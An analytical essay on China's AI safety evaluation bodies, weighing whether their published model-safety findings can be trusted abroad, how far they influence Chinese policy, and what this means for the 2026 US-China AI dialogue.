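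Publishing one result that officials would hate is stronger evidence of an institute's independence than publishing several they would tolerate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an independent institute would publish a bad result about a Chinese company nine times out of ten. A controlled institute might still publish it six times out of ten, because officials do not mind most such results. A reader who began with even odds that the institute was independent should then raise the estimate only to 60 percent, which is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6). If officials would hate the result, and a controlled institute would publish it only one time in ten, the same calculation gives 90 percent.

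An unwelcome report might show that a model the CAC had approved gave substantial help with a biological weapon, or that a state agency was using an unsafe system. Beijing-AISI's result for Doubao is a mild example of such a finding. ByteDance offers Doubao to the public, so the product has presumably been through the CAC's registration system, and its score suggests that a model can pass the official tests and still handle catastrophic risks badly. Tong and colleagues do not draw that conclusion about the regulator's tests.

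The main accounts of China's AI safety bodies describe no evaluation that officials withdrew or blocked, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened. If officials had blocked three reports, and each had a 5 percent chance of becoming known, the chance that outsiders would hear of at least one would be about 14 percent. A reader who initially thought it equally likely that officials had blocked three reports or none should, after hearing of no case, raise the probability of none only to about 54 percent.

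Officials have restricted research in another field when a subject became sensitive. In April 2020 two Chinese universities posted notices online that papers on the origin of the coronavirus needed central government approval before publication, then soon removed them. Scientists had published freely on the subject only weeks earlier, but that freedom did not last once the leadership took an interest. A serious accident involving a Chinese AI model could lead to similar restrictions on AI safety research.

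Regular publication makes gaps easier to notice. CAICT announced plans to run its 2026 tests in June and July and then publicise the results, and Concordia issues its reports quarterly. If a promised round never appeared, outsiders could ask why, but they would still have no way of knowing if an evaluator had quietly left out one model.

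## What scholars conclude about credibility and influence

China's AI safety researchers work close to the state, and scholars draw two lessons from this: that foreigners should distrust what the researchers publish, and that the researchers can warn officials who would ignore an outsider. Both could be true, since scientists can tell officials things in private that they would not say in public.

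### Whether outsiders can trust the findings

The argument for distrust has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The party-state can punish a research body by dismissing its head, cutting its money or closing it.
2. A body that fears such punishment will not publish findings that damage the state's interests.
3. Outsiders cannot tell which findings the body has withheld or changed.
4. Outsiders should therefore not trust what it publishes.

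Sheehan warns that Americans cannot simply take Chinese officials' word for what they test. This is a related but milder argument, because it concerns officials rather than researchers.

A ministry can reorganise its own research unit by order, and a university's Party committee can close an institute. Officials seldom seem to use these powers against AI safety researchers, but they may not need to, because a director who expects punishment will avoid giving offence.

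The premise about state interests is weaker, because state agencies want different things. Beijing-AISI and the Shanghai AI Lab have published bad scores for Chinese models, which may annoy a city's industry bureau but suit the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). These bodies probably still won't publish anything the leadership as a whole wants hidden, but that limit affects far fewer findings and gives foreigners little reason to doubt a table of jailbreak scores.

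A finding's credibility also depends on whom it helps. A ministry unit has some reason to keep quiet about serious flaws in domestic models, so a report of such flaws is more credible than a report of no problems. The Shanghai lab's 2025 conclusion that no model had crossed a red line suited Chinese developers, but it suited American developers equally, which makes a political motive less likely.

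### What a repeated test can check

Openness is a much better remedy for falsified findings than for withheld ones. In an open evaluation, the evaluator publishes the test questions, the exact version and settings of the model, the scoring code and ideally the model's answers, so another laboratory can repeat the test and score the answers itself. If a Chinese institute had made a local company's score look better than it was, a laboratory in London would get a worse one.

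Honest laboratories will still get slightly different results. Suppose a model answers 10 percent of a large pool of questions unsafely, and two laboratories each draw 300 questions at random. The standard error of each result, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 300, or about 1.7 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the two results is about 2.4 points. The laboratories could easily differ by four points without either cheating, but a gap of 15 points would need another explanation.

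Repeating a test works best with open-weight models, because the developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it between tests. Tests for the most worrying capabilities are the hardest to publish. A laboratory that published its questions about making a pathogen might help people who want to make one, so outsiders may have to accept the score without seeing the test.

Researchers also cannot repeat a test they have never heard of. Suppose an institute tests 40 models and finds a serious flaw in ten of them, but officials withhold five of those ten reports. The public record then shows flaws in five of 35 models, or about 14 percent, when the true share is 25 percent. A foreign laboratory could repeat all 35 published tests and confirm every result without learning that any reports were withheld.

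Medicine has had the same problem with drug trials. Since 2005 leading medical journals have generally refused to publish trials that weren't registered in advance, because registration lets people notice when a trial's results never appear. A Chinese institute could do something similar by announcing which models it will test, and for what, before it starts. CAICT's announced testing dates are a small step in this direction, but announcing a list of models would make it much harder to drop one without anyone noticing.

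Open evaluation therefore removes part of the case for distrust. Foreigners can believe a particular score that they or others can check, but they have less reason to believe a general claim about how safe Chinese models are, because it depends on results they may not have seen.

### The evaluator that China lacks

Unreleased models are the hardest case, because only people the developer admits can test them. Everyone else has to trust the testers, and Paul Triolo thinks China does not yet have the right body for this. In the conference report he wrote with Graylin and colleagues, he writes that Shanghai builds many of the technical tools for evaluating advanced models, while Tsinghua and Beijing-AISI work out which risks to test for and why. He thinks the remaining task is to combine these strengths in "a trusted national capability for independent frontier model evaluation". He cites METR,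 the British institute and Apollo Research, a British evaluator known for its work on deceptive AI, as foreign comparisons.

The comparisons show that Triolo cannot mean strict independence, since the British institute belongs to a government and METR once let a developer approve the text of its report. But these bodies depend on different people, so a reader who suspects that ministers have influenced one can look at another's findings.

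China could perhaps build trust the same way, without creating a new agency, if several bodies with different patrons tested each important model before release. The city of Shanghai funds one capable evaluator, and a Beijing city bureau apparently supervises another. Foreigners would learn more from their disagreements than from a joint statement. This check would be weaker, however, because leading experts hold many overlapping posts and evaluators have no clear legal right to see a competitor's unreleased model.

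Triolo's reservation about a trusted evaluator is more persuasive because he was otherwise impressed by the Chinese institutions. He thinks foreigners who kept asking where China's safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question, since a network can do the same work. He also writes that Chinese and foreign evaluators face very similar technical problems, although they differ in independence, transparency and authority. His optimism rests partly on a conference where these institutions were presenting their best work.

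### The case for influence

Singer and colleagues see more value in closeness to government. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A small group of Chinese scientists and policy experts worried about severe AI risks before the leadership did.
2. Their posts and reputations gave them access to officials.
3. They used this access, and ideas from abroad, to press for new institutions and policies.
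4. Official policy then moved further or sooner than it would have without them.

There is good evidence that the worry is sincere. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Andrew Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi had signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Such warnings may also bring invitations abroad, but the argument depends only on these people having pressed for action, whatever their motives.

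Remarks by the American physicist Max Tegmark at BAAI's annual conference in June 2024 prompted several Chinese panellists to speak warmly of creating a Chinese safety institute. Yao and others publicly called for one the next month. They also have well-documented access to officials.

It is hard to show that policy changed because of China's AI safety research bodies. Singer and colleagues write only that an April 2025 speech by Xi suggests the group "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking. They also think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. With that motive, it would have created the association even if no scientist had convinced it that AI was dangerous.

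### Four official moves

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee adopted a reform programme at its Third Plenum that included a system for supervising AI safety. The official explainer mentioned risks to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in the *People's Daily*, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. At least one official therefore took the goal to cover advanced AI, but he was interpreting the decision after it had been adopted.

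The scientists' public campaign for an institute came too late to explain the text. By Xi's account, drafting began in November 2023, so most of the work was over when Yao spoke in Shanghai. Private advice could have reached the drafters earlier. Officials could also have brought the idea home themselves from the Bletchley summit, which a Chinese vice minister attended the month drafting began. The researchers may have contributed, but the risks listed in the explainer suggest that extinction was not the drafters' main concern.

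In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's leadership body of about two dozen people, held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". The session came only two months after CnAISDA's launch, so the two may be connected.

But the expert who lectured the Politburo that day, Zheng Nanning, is a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA. Academics do reach the top leadership, as Gao Wen did at the first AI session in 2018. Neither lecturer came from the group that built the association, although its members could have advised on the text. DeepSeek's success that January had also given the leadership a strong reason to discuss AI, and much of the session was about technological self-reliance.

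The safety commitments that Chinese companies made in December 2024 are the best evidence that foreign ideas spread through Chinese institutions. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI developers from several countries had promised to publish safety frameworks setting risk thresholds at which a company would have to act. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at the time, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. Seven months after the Seoul summit, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance produced a Chinese version with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. It covered practices such as safety teams, testing, data protection and transparency about models.

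The Chinese project likely borrowed from the foreign one, given the order of events and the similar format. Specialists did much of the work, since CAICT ran the project with the alliance. However, CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, so the ministry may have been using its own staff without any outsider persuading it. The project also cannot be CnAISDA's achievement, because it predates CnAISDA. Foreign governments could sometimes bring in a Chinese company directly, as Zhipu's signature in Seoul shows.

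It is less clear that the commitments changed how companies behave. They are voluntary and carried no obvious penalty for companies that ignored them. In July 2026, Graylin still found that leading Chinese developers treated safety mostly as compliance with government rules. Researchers may therefore have had more success getting companies to sign commitments than getting them to do anything expensive.

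On 17 July 2026 Xi gave his first keynote at the World AI Conference, then in its ninth year. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him saying China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that advocates international limits on advanced AI, collected statements that support its hopes for cooperation, so the selection is one-sided. The paper also gives the wrong date for CnAISDA's founding. The quotation is still striking because Xi named the risk that Yao and Zeng had been describing for years. Triolo called Xi's reference to safety groundbreaking.

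Some of the wording has a history that outsiders can trace:

| Date | Document or speaker | Relevant wording |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | National expert committee | AI must always remain under human control |
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations | "risk warning and response mechanisms"; no risks "beyond human control" |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA's proposals in Paris | Early warnings about AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks |
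| April 2025 | Politburo study session | "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" |
| July 2026 | Xi's keynote | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response; AI "always under human control" |

The phrase about human control supports the case for influence because it first appeared in a document from the expert committee that Xue Lan chaired and Zeng belonged to. Sheehan also believes that the science ministry's expert committees influenced the language of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

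The language of warning and response supports it much less. Zhang used this language at the United Nations 19 months before CnAISDA existed. It also resembles the chapter headings of China's 2007 Emergency Response Law, which deals with disasters and accidents generally. Officials who came to see AI as a public safety problem would probably have used these terms without a scientist's help. Events abroad may also explain the 2026 speech, since Anthropic's Mythos model had already intensified the American debate about releasing dangerous systems.

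None of the four cases has evidence that would settle the question, such as a draft that changed after a named adviser commented on it. A historian with access to the archives might find such a draft.

Two of the scientists, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, asked for a national safety institute, but the government created an association with no visible staff or budget. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that the group holds a minority position in a policy debate dominated by development and competitiveness. The group seems to have had most influence in speeches and international forums, where the leadership could agree without giving up much. A rule that delayed a leading company's model because of a frontier risk would be far better evidence of its power.

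### The people foreigners meet

Sheehan writes that the people in China best placed to talk to Americans about AI often have little real power at home, while those with power often lack the experience or inclination to deal with foreigners. The CAC, for example, runs China's mandatory model tests and has direct access to the Party's top leaders. It dealt extensively with American technology companies in the early 2010s, when they still hoped to enter China, but as far as Sheehan knows, it has little experience of discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials.

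This also affects research on influence. Foreign scholars can most easily interview Chinese experts who speak English, attend conferences abroad and want to explain themselves. These experts may overstate their importance, or know more about their own efforts than about what happened inside a ministry. Singer and colleagues also drew on Chinese media reports and Party documents, which reduces but cannot remove this problem.

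Sheehan's observation has exceptions. He thinks Yao, Xue and institutions such as the Shanghai AI Lab play quite significant roles in AI testing and policy, but he is unsure whether CnAISDA gives them any power they didn't already have. A foreign institute should therefore care more about a person's other jobs than about whether they represent CnAISDA. Zhou Bowen, for example, can presumably do more about a proposed test as chair of the standards group than as one of CnAISDA's experts.

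### Autonomy and access

Scholars studied similar questions about Chinese think tanks long before AI safety became a prominent topic. In *Chinese Civilian Foreign Policy Research Institutes*, Glaser and Saunders (2002) distinguished four sources of influence: a place in the bureaucracy, expert knowledge, personal ties to leaders, and experience from an earlier career. Xue's post as a State Council counsellor is an example of the first, and Fu Ying's years as a diplomat are an example of the last. Yao has expert knowledge and a Turing Award, which officials can't take away, so he can probably risk being blunter than someone whose influence depends on an appointment.

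Xue has studied the subject himself, writing *Think Tanks in Transitional China* (2007) with Xufeng Zhu. Zhu's later survey, *The Influence of Think Tanks in the Chinese Policy Process* (2009), examined how official links and personal ties help institutes reach decision-makers. On this evidence, closeness to government is a large part of what makes a Chinese institute useful to people who want to change policy.

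Chinese institutes often stay silent in public to keep their access to officials. They commonly send their advice in confidential reports, and count it as a success when a leader writes a comment on one. An institute that criticised a ministry in public before using this channel might find that nobody read its next report. A warning about a dangerous model could therefore be very influential without leaving any record that a foreign reader could check. This confidentiality supports the argument that the institutes have influence, but it also makes it harder to answer the argument that they should be distrusted.

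The Unirule Institute of Economics chose more autonomy. Mao Yushi and other economists founded it in Beijing in 1993, and it became known for criticising state monopolies. In 2018 the authorities revoked the licence of its consulting company. Unirule announced in August 2019 that it would close, after officials had declared it unregistered. Other groups therefore can't count on a company registration to protect them, although Unirule's challenge to the state's role in the economy was more politically dangerous than research on whether chatbots help people make weapons.

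Some outsiders have had more success. In "Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0" (2009), Andrew Mertha studied disputes over Chinese dams and found that activists, journalists and officials from weaker agencies could act as policy entrepreneurs when the bureaucracy was divided. Premier Wen Jiabao suspended plans for dams on the Nu River in 2004 after such a campaign. AI safety also involves rival agencies, so a determined researcher may find an official who welcomes an awkward finding. Mertha's cases predate Xi's rule, though, and the Party has since tightened its control. In its 2015 guidelines for think tanks, the Party called for both better expertise and firm Party leadership.

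### Working with Chinese institutes

For foreign partners, legal obstacles can be greater than doubts about credibility. The US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025, so anyone sending it goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence. Published research generally falls outside these rules, so an American evaluator can read BAAI's papers and repeat its tests, though they may need a licence to send BAAI an unpublished testing tool. Some exchanges within standards organisations are exempt, which makes standards work easier than joint research.

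The listing was a national security decision and is little evidence of the quality of BAAI's evaluations. Singer and colleagues nevertheless expect it to make contact with CnAISDA's members more difficult. Sharing American software with the whole association would also mean sharing it with BAAI, so working with one member at a time is simpler. Even then, many American policymakers fear that technical cooperation could improve China's ability to build dangerous systems, and members of Congress have proposed restrictions on joint AI research.

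Other governments have been freer to work with these bodies. Singer and colleagues report that Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming and that Britain's institute had approached Chinese organisations. The work with Singapore shows that a foreign government found BAAI a usable testing partner despite BAAI's public funding. That work may have preceded the American listing, however, so it does not show that the listing had no effect.

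Joint testing also reduces the need for trust. Two institutes could each write a secret set of questions, run both sets on the same open-weight model and exchange results at the same time. If the Chinese institute understated the dangers of a Chinese model, the foreign institute's results would differ. The partners could limit the questions to subjects that would not teach either side how to build a weapon.

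In Shanghai, Graylin found interest in arrangements like this. Several contacts brought up the idea of an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Speakers at a session on cooperation proposed shared test suites and mutual recognition of results. They cited the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for avoiding incidents at sea while remaining adversaries. But the distrust was mutual, and Graylin's Chinese contacts doubted that the United States would keep its side of an agreement.

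### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The official AI dialogue that the US and China agreed on in May 2026 has moved slowly. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued that July that the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses. In their view, the talks are worth having even if the Chinese participants have no independence, because Washington can still learn something about Beijing's priorities from carefully prepared official answers.

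The first conversation took place in September, during trade talks in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it was part of the existing mechanism for economic consultations. According to CCTV News, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the two sides. Sheehan had named He Lifeng as Bessent's most logical counterpart. He Lifeng formerly ran the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), CnAISDA's reported patron, but his main responsibility is the economy, and the safety researchers whom foreigners know best did not lead the talks.

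Later that month, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the governments agreed to hold the next round in November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but Xinhua kept the ordinary term. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

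On 10 November Bessent gave the clearest account so far of what the talks might cover. He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

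Competition continued that week. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Bessent described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On 24 November Caixin published a commentary calling for the two sides to discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Its caption still described the next round of the dialogue as scheduled for that month. It is unclear whether a separate round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs will probably take up much of their time.

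The items on this agenda require different amounts of trust in Chinese research bodies. An incident alert comes from a government anyway, and it mainly needs to be fast and accurate. The CAC could explain how it tests models before release, and American specialists could judge the methods on their merits. A Chinese assurance that a particular unreleased model is safe would be much harder to accept. American experts would want to see the model themselves or hear from an evaluator they trusted, and Beijing would have the same reason to doubt such an assurance from Washington.
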